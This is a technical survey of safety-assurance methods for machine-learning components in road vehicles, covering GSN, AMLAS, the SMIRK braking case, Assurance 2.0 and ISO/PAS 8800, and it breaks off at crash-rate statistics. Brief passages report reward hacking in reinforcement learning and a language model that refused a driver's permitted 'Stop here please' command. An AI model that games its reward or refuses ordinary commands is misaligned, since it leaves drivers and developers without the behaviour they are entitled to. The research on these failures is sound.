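| Claim (a "goal" in GSN) | The detector reports pedestrians in the car's path early enough for the car to stop |
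| Context | Town streets in dry weather and daylight, at up to 50 km/h |
| Assumption | The brakes reach 8 metres per second squared |
| Strategy | Argue separately about pedestrians in full view and pedestrians who are partly hidden |
| Narrower claim A | The detector reports 999 of 1,000 pedestrians in full view within 0.3 seconds |
| Evidence for A (a "solution" in GSN) | A test with 20,000 pedestrians, filmed by the car's own camera |
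| Narrower claim B | The detector does the same for partly hidden pedestrians |
| Evidence for B | None yet |

The context limits the claim, so a failure in snow would not contradict it. The engineers rely on the assumption without proving it here, perhaps because the brake team is responsible for it. A small diamond marks claim B as undeveloped, so a reviewer can see the gap immediately. GSN also has an element for justifications, such as why the two groups of pedestrians together include everyone.

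The diagram shows what depends on what, but it would look the same whether the 20,000 pedestrians came from one street or from 500 cities. Chen and colleagues point out that GSN offers little guidance on whether evidence is good enough, and that developers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

Engineers often start from a pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the details of their own system. This saves work and spreads good practice. But Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025) that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

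### The six stages of AMLAS

The York method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), divides assurance work into six stages and provides a pattern for each (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*).

| Stage | Claim that developers must support | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in the defined environment | The arguments of the later stages |
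| 2. Requirements | The model meets those requirements after their translation into measurable terms | Expert review or simulation of the translation, plus the results of stage 5 |
| 3. Data | The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient | Checks of the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
| 4. Learning | The development of the model was sufficient | A log of design decisions and the developers' own tests |
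| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data that played no part in its development | Independent tests, and proofs where they are possible |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its allocated requirements once it is part of the vehicle | Integration tests and monitoring in use |

Stage 1 assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle have allocated the right requirements to the component. These engineers also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. If their hazard analysis overlooked overturned trailers, the network's developers could complete all six stages without noticing the omission.

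Stage 2 is probably the hardest. In one of the guidance's examples, a detector must identify pedestrians at a crossing, in their correct position, from 50 metres away. One of the resulting requirements is that the box the detector draws around a person may be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. Developers can measure the size of a box, but Hawkins and colleagues note that they generally can't measure a model's risk directly. Networks with the same score can also differ in how dangerous they are. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph counts as one error, and so does reading it as 70 mph, though the second is likely to be more dangerous.

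In stage 3, developers write requirements for the data, much as Salay and Czarnecki had proposed for ISO 26262. The images should come from a camera in the right position (relevance), cover the expected conditions (completeness), have correct labels (accuracy) and include enough of each kind of object (balance). They then split the data into three sets: one for training, one for their own tests, and one that an independent team uses for verification and the developers never see. Paterson and colleagues want the verification set to contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases, gathered by people trying to make the network fail.

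Developers may have to return to an earlier stage when they find a problem, even after release. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for prostate cancer. When hospitals used it, they found hazards that the original analysis had missed. In one, the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue. Its developers had to go back to the hazard analysis behind stage 1.

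### SMIRK: emergency braking on a simulated country road

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied all six stages to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians. They published the code, the images and the whole argument. SMIRK runs only in a commercial driving simulator, and they warn that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

The operational design domain (ODD) was deliberately very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The assurance argument for even this small domain required 34 items of documentation, data and evidence.

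SMIRK's radar first detects an object and calculates the time until a collision. If this is less than four seconds (78 metres at 70 km/h), SMIRK sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a detection network with about 7.5 million weights. If the network finds a pedestrian, an autoencoder checks that part of the image, and SMIRK rejects the object if it looks too unlike the training data. A few simple rules then rule out impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes all these checks, SMIRK brakes at full power.

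The autoencoder is meant to prevent needless braking. In a hazard workshop, the project team judged that missing a pedestrian would be a more severe hazard than braking needlessly, but that the driver could still brake. If the car brakes for no reason, the driver can do almost nothing about it. Leaving doubtful cases to the driver is reasonable for a driver assistance system, but in a car without a supervising driver, there could be nobody to brake in those cases.

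The simulator had eight human figures and five geometric shapes. Each figure crossed the road or moved along it in 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and positions. The developers trained the detector on two men and a woman, with a cylinder as an example of a non-pedestrian, and tested it on two other figures. Engineers from a different company then verified it on the remaining three: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. This separation was a good decision because a detector that had only memorised the training figures would probably have done badly on the new ones.

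The verification set contained 208,884 images. The table shows the results for four of the six performance requirements.

| Measurement | Limit used in the tests | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correctly detected pedestrian, up to 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, up to 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, up to 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
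| Groups of five successive images with two or more misses, up to 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also met its requirements for speed and for locating pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box is at least half of the area they cover together. A badly placed box around a real pedestrian therefore counts as a "false detection", even though braking would be the right response.

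Without the autoencoder, the detector made too many false detections, about half of them pyramids. The autoencoder rejected every geometric shape, but it also rejected real pedestrians, and the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. About 92 percent of the additional misses were in the group of male pedestrians, and the only adult man in the verification data was a construction worker. The autoencoder apparently often rejected him as unfamiliar, perhaps because of his clothing. This matters because construction workers are more likely than most people to be standing in the road. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object that it has rejected once, so one wrong rejection before braking begins can stop it from braking for that person at all.

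The requirement in the last row of the table does not match the limit used to test it. As written, SMIRK must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image in 99 percent of five-image sequences. That allows 1 percent of sequences to fail, but the tests allowed 3 percent. The result of 2.3 percent meets only the looser limit, yet the verification report states that SMIRK met all its requirements. This may be a clerical error, but the published evidence contradicts one of the published claims.

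Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, and repeated each with small random changes. To pass, SMIRK had to begin braking at the first opportunity, and it did so every time. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the original 25 scenarios. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away while the car was driving at 16 metres per second, and the impact speed was 15.99. A car that immediately braked at 8 metres per second squared would have slowed to about 3.4, or to about 11 with half a second's delay. Late detection can't explain the difference, so the cause may be how the simulated brakes responded.

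The paper reports many other limits. SMIRK missed about a fifth of the pedestrians who were only partly inside the camera image, as when entering its view. Hardly anything in the simulated scenery varied except the clouds, so the detector encountered very few kinds of things that were not pedestrians. All pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all the geometric shapes shared a simpler one. Borg and colleagues did not systematically study how the argument would change for a real car. The companies involved were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the validity of their work.

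### From three figures to every pedestrian

SMIRK's safety case depends most heavily on the inference that, because the detector met its limits on the verification images, it will recognise pedestrians throughout the ODD. There are more than 200,000 images, but they show only three people, and successive images are a tenth of a second apart and nearly identical. For judging how well the detector recognises a new person, the sample size is therefore closer to three. The autoencoder did much worse on one of those three people.

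This inference is fairly modest inside the simulator because the ODD contains only the eight figures in the catalogue. On a real country road, it would have to cover people with umbrellas, prams and heavy rucksacks. A single common kind of pedestrian that the detector often misses, or that the autoencoder often rejects, would defeat the inference. Evidence that the detector responds differently to real and simulated images would also defeat it.

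Even if the inference holds, someone has to justify the limits. The 93 percent limit comes from the AMLAS guidance, where it is only an example of a possible requirement. Borg and colleagues adopted it and then checked it in a feasibility analysis and the system tests. Those checks can show that SMIRK is able to reach the limit, but the limit isn't derived from an acceptable number of collisions. A detector that completely missed one pedestrian in 40 and recognised all the others perfectly would pass all four tests in the table.

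### Components that learn by trial and error

AMLAS mainly addresses networks trained on labelled examples. Imrie and colleagues adapted it into AMLAS-RL, which covers components trained by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually learns to collect more reward. Such a program might control a vehicle's wheels directly.

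The biggest change is in stage 3. Because the program generates its own experience, the developers write plans for training and for their own tests instead of assembling datasets. An independent team writes a verification plan that the developers don't see. The requirements for data now apply largely to the simulator, which must, for example, reproduce the vehicle's real dynamics. Testers have to consider whole sequences of actions, since a single turn of the wheels is rarely safe or unsafe on its own. They also look for reward hacking, in which a program earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. A delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous for some loads.

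The example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It has to reach its destination before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones. After it passed the developers' tests, the verification team tried it in 500 random situations and in 250 that began close to the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified probabilistic model of its behaviour, which they analysed with a model checker.

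| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Probabilistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the destination in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average | 17.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Near the obstacle, the vehicle failed two requirements. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to stage 3, so the example never reaches deployment. These failures count in the method's favour, because tests the developers hadn't seen exposed a weakness their own tests had missed.

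The test results don't fully justify the verdicts. A success rate of 60.8 percent in 500 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 56 and 65 percent, and 57.6 percent in 250 trials doesn't clearly show a true rate below 60 percent. For unsafe zones, as in SMIRK, the test is less strict than the requirement. The requirement forbids spending more than 20 time steps in those zones on any mission, but the tests compare only the average with this limit, and an average of 15.5 could include many missions that exceeded it.

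The published formulas also contain apparent misprints. One, read literally, requires the vehicle to collide with the obstacle in at least 60 percent of missions.

### Bias, confidence and failure rates

An AMLAS argument is as open to confirmation bias as any other safety case. Loba and colleagues warn that developers can't obtain a sound argument just by collecting the documents that standards require. They favour a scheme by the safety researcher Tim Kelly, in which developers write a preliminary argument after setting the requirements, an interim one after the initial design, and a final one before the system enters service.

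SMIRK's developers took sensible precautions, including formal inspections of the requirements and an independent verification team, but the discrepancy between 1 and 3 percent remained. One example is little evidence of how common such mistakes are, but it shows that reviewers can miss one even in a small and unusually transparent project. Publication at least lets outsiders find such mistakes later, which they can't do when a safety case is confidential.

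It is also hard to say how confident anyone should be in the conclusion. Small doubts accumulate, so an argument with ten independent steps, each 95 percent likely to be right, has only about a 60 percent chance of being right at every step. In practice, nobody knows how to assign these probabilities, and the steps are not independent. If simulated images are a poor substitute for real ones, the arguments about data, verification and deployment can all fail together. Chen and colleagues discuss a framework that estimates the reliability of learned components statistically, but engineers have to set up its models by hand, and it mainly covers the time before release. They list measuring confidence among the unsolved problems.

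Perhaps the most serious objection is that a company can follow every stage carefully and still produce a component that fails too often. SMIRK began to brake in all 50 pedestrian scenarios, including repeats. Even if these had been a random sample of real encounters, the true rate of failures to brake could be as high as 6 percent (at 95 percent confidence). ISO 26262 has the same weakness for conventional software, but there is less experience to suggest that careful work is enough for a neural network.

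Paterson and colleagues acknowledge much of this and consider it an open question how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify the data requirements in terms of safety, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid during use. AMLAS is therefore more helpful for deciding which claims need support than how much support is enough. It has still informed guidance for defence and healthcare, as well as the work on ISO/PAS 8800.

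### Writing the doubts into the argument

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, the method that counters confirmation bias by making developers record defeaters. It also restricts the argument to five kinds of step:

- Concretion makes a vague claim specific, for example by turning "the car is safe for pedestrians" into "the car brakes for pedestrians within 80 metres".
- Substitution replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one.
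- Decomposition splits a claim into parts.
- Calculation derives a claim from numbers.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test result or an analysis.

A step can have a side claim that states why it is justified. In SMIRK's case, the developers would replace "the detector recognises pedestrians throughout the ODD" with "the detector recognises the pedestrians in the verification images". The side claim would be that the three figures in those images represent everyone the car might meet. Stating this claim explicitly makes it much easier to attack. Possible defeaters include "unless the autoencoder rejects people in work clothes" and "unless the tests use a looser limit than the requirement".

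Ideally, developers continue until they reach what the method calls indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn their judgement. This standard is very hard to meet for a car on public roads, where new information arrives every day.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the development of an end-to-end self-driving system. They divide the safety case into phases for requirements, verification and validation, and post-deployment, and divide each phase into the steps of its life cycle. For every step, developers consider six categories borrowed from quality control in manufacturing: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. For the labelling of training images, for example, they might ask who labelled the images, what software and instructions they used, and how errors were measured. Developers enter the results in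 spreadsheet templates, and software can draw diagrams from them.

Chen and colleagues intend this scheme to produce a complete set of safety arguments. But the six categories and the defeaters, like the prompts in UL 4600, are little help with a hazard that nobody on the team has thought of. They list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the method's remaining problems.

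Experiments could measure how much defeaters help reviewers. Two groups could examine the same safety case with the same planted errors, with defeaters included in only one group's version. Researchers could then count the errors each group finds. SMIRK would be a good subject because it already contains at least one real error that its reviewers missed.

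## The first standard for AI in road vehicles, worked through on a stop-sign detector, 2024 to 2026

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the first standard specifically for AI in road vehicles. Like AMLAS, it has developers argue from safety requirements through data and testing to the finished component, but it also connects this argument to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A month later, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applied the standard to a neural network that recognises stop signs. Hawkins gives numbers for most of the requirements, so readers can check whether each one follows from the one before.

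### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

The standard applies to safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. According to ISO, the 172-page document focuses on machine learning in general, not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. AI outside the car is also relevant if it affects the car's safety, as a roadside object-detection system might, but the standard doesn't cover the development of such systems.

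The kind of failure determines which of the older standards applies. If the memory that holds a network's weights can fail, engineers use ISO 26262 with adaptations for AI. If the network can miss a sign in low sun, they use ISO 21448 with the additions in ISO/PAS 8800. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some AI that ISO 21448 does not. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance and doesn't have to interpret the car's surroundings.

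Hazard analysis remains part of the older standards, so developers who use ISO/PAS 8800 start from safety requirements somebody else derived. They may skip a component if the analysis gave it no ASIL. Abbaspour and colleagues, of the chipmaker Qualcomm, consider skipping such components a mistake. Their QM-rated hands-off steering function relies on learned perception software to decide whether a road is suitable, and they argue that this software needs analysis under both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448. This seems right, since the QM rating reflects the driver's responsibility, not how well the software works.

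Developers also have to set and justify their own error rates. ISO explains that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for a standard to prescribe in detail what makes the remaining risk acceptably low. ISO/PAS 8800 instead offers principles for a project-specific assurance argument.

### From requirements to cars in use

Developers first refine the requirements they have received and define the input space, the set of inputs that the AI system must handle. They define it partly in human terms, such as weather and road type, and partly in technical terms, such as image resolution. Hawkins lists the rules for each step. Each refined requirement must trace back to an external requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. If the system meets a requirement in only part of the input space, its developers must report this to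 the team responsible for the surrounding system, which can then restrict where the car drives or add another sensor.

Data have a lifecycle of their own, from collection to maintenance. Developers analyse how gaps in a dataset could cause the system to violate a safety requirement, and write data requirements to prevent this. For example, if a detector might miss signs in heavy rain, a data requirement could specify how many images the dataset needs from those conditions. Later, developers test the individual AI components and then the assembled system. Every component test needs a pass criterion.

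The part on cars in use, about ten pages long, covers field data, the evaluation of newly discovered risks and periodic reviews of the assurance argument. For a stop-sign detector, a manufacturer could record every place where the map contains a stop sign but the detector reports none. Some of these records would be map errors, but the rest would be real misses that no test had revealed.

It also covers what has to happen after retraining, including renewed validation and approval. The approval presumably comes from the manufacturer, since a voluntary standard can't oblige a government authority to approve anything.

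### Two related documents

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the safety of complete automated driving systems. Its Annex B, according to ISO, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. The team responsible for an automated car could therefore use ISO/TS 5083 for the whole system and ISO/PAS 8800 for its stop-sign detector.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, is a technical report for all industries. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts AI technology into three classes:

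| Class | Can engineers show that it is safe enough? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards | The C++ libraries that run a network |
| II | Yes, if they add further requirements and methods | Some deep learning models |
| III | Not with any method known when the report appeared | Other deep learning models |

The report also grades how the technology is used, from level A1, where AI can make automated decisions within a safety-related system, to level D, where engineers have isolated the AI so that it can't affect safety functions. A stop-sign detector in an automated car would be at A1. At that level it matters a great deal whether the detector is in Class II or Class III. It is in Class II if adequate additional methods exist, but the classification doesn't settle whether they do, which is what developers were trying to find out. ISO/PAS 8800 adopts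 many of the report's concepts but doesn't explicitly use its classes.

### The stop-sign detector

The system in the example cleans up each camera image, draws boxes around possible signs and assigns a type to each box. Other software combines the results with information from other sources in a database of objects, which the car uses to decide what to do. Hawkins builds the argument in these steps:

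| Step | What the example contains |
|---|---|
| Whole vehicle | A permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, without a figure |
| Missed signs | Correct detection in 95% of frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres |
| False detections | A limit of 99% per frame, in ambiguous wording |
| Position | Within 1.2 metres of the true position |
| Score for the network | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 in all listed conditions |
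| Data | About 52,000 images of German signs, plus synthetic images |
| Robustness | The score stays at 0.90 or higher up to a haze level of 0.5 |

The stop-sign example is an illustration, not the safety case of a real car. It goes through the lifecycle once, whereas Hawkins expects a real project to return to earlier steps many times. It also leaves out some of the standard's requirements and assumes that others handle hardware faults and conventional software errors. The gaps between its steps still matter, because a developer who used it as a template would have to close them.

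### Ninety-five percent of frames

A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds. If its camera takes 10 images a second, it records about 58 frames of each stop sign. A detector that just meets the 95 percent requirement misses the sign in about three of those frames on average, which hardly matters as long as it finds the sign in the others.

If the misses were independent, the probability of missing a sign in all 58 frames would be 0.05⁵⁸, or less than 10⁻⁷⁵. But successive frames show the same sign in the same light, with the same graffiti or behind the same branch. In the worst case, the detector misses one sign in 20 in every frame and finds the other 19 in every frame. This detector meets the 95 percent requirement, but the car passes one stop sign in 20 without detecting it. Real detectors fall between these extremes, and the percentage of frames in which they detect a sign isn't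 enough to determine where.

This breaks the link to the vehicle-level requirement. Suppose the car encounters 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles and may miss one. In the worst case, the detector would miss ten. Hawkins gives neither figure. He attributes the permissible number of misses to an analysis in line with ISO 26262, but that standard sets no acceptable rate for errors of this kind. Developers would more likely have to derive that number from an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448.

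Counting frames also gives slow driving too much weight. A car that creeps towards a stop sign in a queue at 5 km/h records 576 frames. If half of all approaches are like this and the rest are at 50 km/h, a detector that makes no mistakes in the slow approaches could miss every frame in more than half of the fast ones and still reach 95 percent overall.

A requirement for each sign would solve both problems. For example, the detector might have to report 999 of every 1,000 signs in at least ten frames each before the car needs to brake. Hawkins mentions that the system architect can specify how many detections each sign needs, but the 95 percent requirement doesn't include such a number. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below one in 1,000, developers would need to test the detector on about 3,000 different signs without a miss. Adding thousands of frames of the same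 signs would help very little.

The limit for false detections has the same weakness. Hawkins presumably means that the detector may report a nonexistent sign in less than 1 percent of frames, although the wording could be read as allowing almost any number of false detections. At 10 frames a second, a 1 percent rate is 360 false detections an hour. If the car reacts only to three in a row, and the errors are independent, it would react to a nonexistent sign about once every 28 hours. But the errors are probably not independent, because an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in one frame is likely to look like one in the next.

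The distance of 80 metres is easier to defend. Hawkins derives it from the car's maximum speed and its braking in bad conditions, again without giving figures. If the car brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, after a one-second delay, it can stop within 80 metres from speeds up to about 69 km/h. From 60 mph (97 km/h) it would need almost 150 metres, so the argument has to include a maximum speed.

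### One score for three requirements

Developers need a measurement that they can calculate during training and testing. Hawkins uses mean average precision, which depends on two quantities:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all signs in the images

The detector gives each detection a confidence score. If developers accept detections with lower scores, recall rises but precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and it equals 1 for a perfect detector. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box sufficiently, so average precision also depends on the box's position. Mean average precision is the mean of the average precision values, usually across object types.

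A score of 0.90 does not guarantee that the detector finds 95 percent of the signs. A detector that finds only 90 percent of them and never makes a false detection has a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.9, so the area under its precision-recall curve is 0.90. This detector meets the requirement for the score but misses twice as many signs as the safety requirement allows.

The score also covers every confidence threshold, while the car uses only one. If developers set that threshold high to avoid false detections, the same network with the same score might find only 60 percent of the signs. And if the score is averaged over all 43 sign types in the data, the network could reach 0.90 without recognising any stop signs, provided it scores 0.93 on the other 42. Hawkins words the requirement as applying to stop signs, which avoids this problem if developers calculate the score for stop signs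 alone. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that a single metric loses information and can hide safety issues.

The overlap score also fails to capture the position requirement, but in a different way. The 1.2 metres presumably include distance along the road, whereas boxes in an image are flat. Suppose a sign 0.75 metres wide and 80 metres away appears about 9.4 pixels wide in the camera image. If the detector shifts the box sideways by 15 pixels, equivalent to 1.2 metres, it no longer overlaps the true box and counts as an error. If the detector makes the box one pixel too wide and too high, the overlap is still 82 percent, which many tests would accept. But a car that estimated distance from the width of the box would place the sign almost 8 metres too close.

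Hawkins recognises that developers must justify the threshold. He suggests showing that any box that scores badly enough to fail the test also exceeds the position-error limit of 1.2 metres. But developers need to know the converse, that every position error above 1.2 metres lowers the score enough to fail the test, and the enlarged box is a counterexample. It would be simpler to measure missed signs, false detections and position errors separately, at the threshold the car will use.

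### German images for British roads

The detector is for the United Kingdom, but the images come from German roads. Hawkins sets five data requirements and describes how the developers check each one.

| Requirement | Support in the example |
|---|---|
| Images resemble those from the car's camera | Another camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs in the images exist on UK roads | Developers remove images with other signs |
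| Boxes enclose the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Training for the people who label images, and random checks |
| Equal numbers of images for each UK sign | Developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and drop surplus speed limits |
| Images for every viable combination of conditions | Developers add synthetic images where too few real ones exist |

Removing foreign signs keeps irrelevant signs out of the data, but the data still lack British signs that don't exist in Germany. This matters little for stop signs, which look much alike in the two countries, although the surroundings and the side of the road differ. It matters more for the requirement that the data contain equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations, which cover far more than 43 types. In the verification competition described earlier, the best classifier of German signs did noticeably worse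 on Belgian ones. Testing on British images would show whether a similar drop occurs here.

The evidence for the camera is thin. Two cameras with the same resolution can differ in lens, exposure and mounting height, and Hawkins notes that the images must reflect the camera's position on the vehicle. The developers also start training from a network previously used in an automated truck, where the camera was probably higher. This matters less because further training changes the weights and testing would reveal a poor result, provided the test images come from the correct camera.

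The requirement for combinations is the hardest to meet. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damage. That gives

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

Some of the combinations, such as strong glare in thick fog, may not be viable. But if the 52,000 images are spread evenly over 43 types of sign, only about 1,200 show stop signs, which is fewer than one per combination.

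The number of different signs may be much smaller still. If each sign appears in 30 successive frames, the 1,200 images show about 40 stop signs. The developers set aside 20 percent of the images for their own tests. If they choose individual images at random, nearly every sign will appear in both the training data and the test data, and the network can do well by remembering the signs' surroundings. If they set aside whole signs, they have only eight to test on, and a network that detects all eight could still miss up to 31 percent of stop signs (at 95 percent confidence). The separate verification data can help only if they include many new signs.

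The developers fill the gap in heavy-rain images with synthetic ones. They use generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog, and check random samples of the AI's output. People can recognise unrealistic rain, but a network may react to differences that people don't notice, as Ghalan and colleagues found with fog. The verification team also alters existing images when real ones are unavailable. If both teams use the same generator, the detector may learn to handle that generator's rain and then pass a test that contains no other kind. A few hundred real heavy-rain images kept out of training would be a better test than many more synthetic ones.

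### Does half haze mean half fog?

An independent team then verifies the detector on images that include the extremes of each condition and combinations that are difficult for people, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. In fog, the detector is meant to recognise stop signs at least as well as a competent human driver. The evidence is that one candidate network keeps a mean average precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. But this result doesn't include how well human drivers perform, so it can't show that the detector matches them.

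Hawkins obtained the result with DeepCert, a method that combines tests with formal verification. Its developers describe it as a tool for image classifiers, which assign a label to an image. A detector must also find the sign in the image. A proof about the classifier would therefore presumably show that haze doesn't change a sign's label, but not that the detector still draws a box around the sign.

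Hawkins states that haze represents fog in these images. If a level of 0.5 means an even mixture of the original image and plain grey, every part of the image loses half its contrast. Real fog affects distant objects more. According to the standard physical formula, the share of haze at distance d is

haze = 1 − e^(−βd), with β ≈ 3 / visibility.

For a sign 80 metres away, a haze of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. If the visibility is only 100 metres, the haze at 80 metres is about 0.91, far above the tested level, and it falls to 0.5 only when the car is 23 metres from the sign. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 32 metres to stop with gentle braking, so it would have to brake harder or overshoot the stop line.

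The test therefore supports a claim about fairly light fog, if the formula and the mixture describe such fog well enough. The requirement also includes "high" fog, but the example doesn't define "high" in terms of haze. Hawkins suggests that developers could respond to a verification result by limiting the system to a certain level of fog. That would be reasonable, but the car would then need to measure fog while driving, and someone would have to assure that measurement too.

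### A battery estimator with a measurable error

Some learned components avoid several of these problems because engineers can measure the right answer. To check a network's estimate of a battery's charge, they can fully charge a cell in a laboratory, add up the current that flows out, and compare the result with the estimate at every moment. They could require that the estimate never be more than 5 percentage points too low. That limit is much more directly related to the hazard than an image score. If a battery is 90 percent full and the network estimates 80 percent, a charger that adds the remaining 20 percent will overfill it.

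Skoglund and colleagues assess such an estimator under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. They leave out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors such as cameras. A conventional monitor reads the voltage and temperature, and can block the network's output before the battery overheats. Unlike a monitor for a stop-sign detector, it doesn't need its own perception. But Skoglund and colleagues point out that some of the safety requirements still apply to the network unless the monitor can respond to every way the network can fail.

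Their experiment tested how an existing network, which processes 300 successive measurements for each estimate, reacts when single bits of its inputs are fixed at 0 or 1. Faults in the voltage readings changed the estimates most and faults in the temperature readings changed them least, even though bits fixed at 0 distorted the temperature readings more than the other readings. Engineers therefore can't predict a fault's effect on the estimate just from how much it changes the input.

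Skoglund and colleagues compared the damaged estimates with the network's own estimates from clean data, not with the true charge, so the experiment did not use the main advantage of the battery case. A network that was always 10 points too low would look perfect in this comparison if the faults didn't change its output. The training data contained only six discharge cycles and no charging phase, which is when overcharging occurs. Skoglund and colleagues left tests of the monitor for future work.

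### Language models from another company

ISO/PAS 8800 is harder to apply if the carmaker didn't train the model. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, drew up a safety argument for large language models that turn a driver's spoken commands into vehicle actions. They found that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 were incomplete for this use.

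A carmaker can specify images for its own stop-sign detector, but it usually has no say over the text another company used to train a language model. It therefore can't trace the original training data to the car's safety requirements. It can still fine-tune the model, test it in the vehicle and add checks around it, so the safety argument has to rely more on these measures.

Another is value alignment, which the standard defines as behaviour that matches human values and what people expect the system to do. Feakins and colleagues report that the standard covers it in only a few short sections. Its suggestions include adversarial testing, an ethical framework and a specification of values. In practice, the specification is often a set of plain-language instructions to the model, an approach they consider untested in safety-critical uses. They also found it unclear how a monitor for such a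 model would work.

Researchers tested four models in Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which one program transcribes speech and a language model selects a driving command. They gave each model 30 spoken commands, ten each for highways, intersections and parking.

| Model | Average time from speech to action | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s |
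| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Over 17 s | 105 s |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 25 metres in 1.8 seconds and almost 1.5 kilometres in 105 seconds. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the fastest model, refused to carry out the command "Stop here please". In another case, the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane. The transcript was empty, but Claude Opus 4.5 still selected a change to the left lane.

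The models agreed with a set of simple keyword rules in 57 to 70 percent of cases, but this isn't a measure of accuracy because the rules themselves make mistakes, such as responding to "Please speed up" with a lane change. Feakins and colleagues present the failures as evidence that such problems exist, which 30 commands are enough to show, and not as evidence of how often they occur.

Some of the results may not last. All four models now have successors, and faster ones could reduce the delays. Developers could also prevent the refusal to stop by having ordinary code respond to the word "stop" before the text reaches the model. The lack of control over training data is more fundamental, because it depends on the relationship between the two companies, not the model's quality.

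### The planned successors

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. ISO had also considered revising the document as a two-part specification, but abandoned those projects. On 7 October it registered two new projects for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Part 2* will contain general requirements for any kind of AI in any vehicle function, and later parts can add requirements for particular methods such as machine learning.

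Standards bodies are also preparing more worked examples. *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, from the German standards institute DIN, lists a technical report begun in June 2026. For industry in general, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes a planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which covers much the same subject as TR 5469 and has requirements for AI in safety functions. Comments closed in April 2026 on a draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples.

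## What driving records can show, 2016 to 2026

The most direct evidence of a car's safety is how often it crashes on real roads. Counting crashes doesn't require knowing what a neural network has learned or whether simulated fog resembles real fog. But serious crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before their rate can be estimated reliably, and by then its developers have usually changed the software.

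### A clean record over n miles

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and its true rate is r deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently of one another, the probability of such a clean record is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

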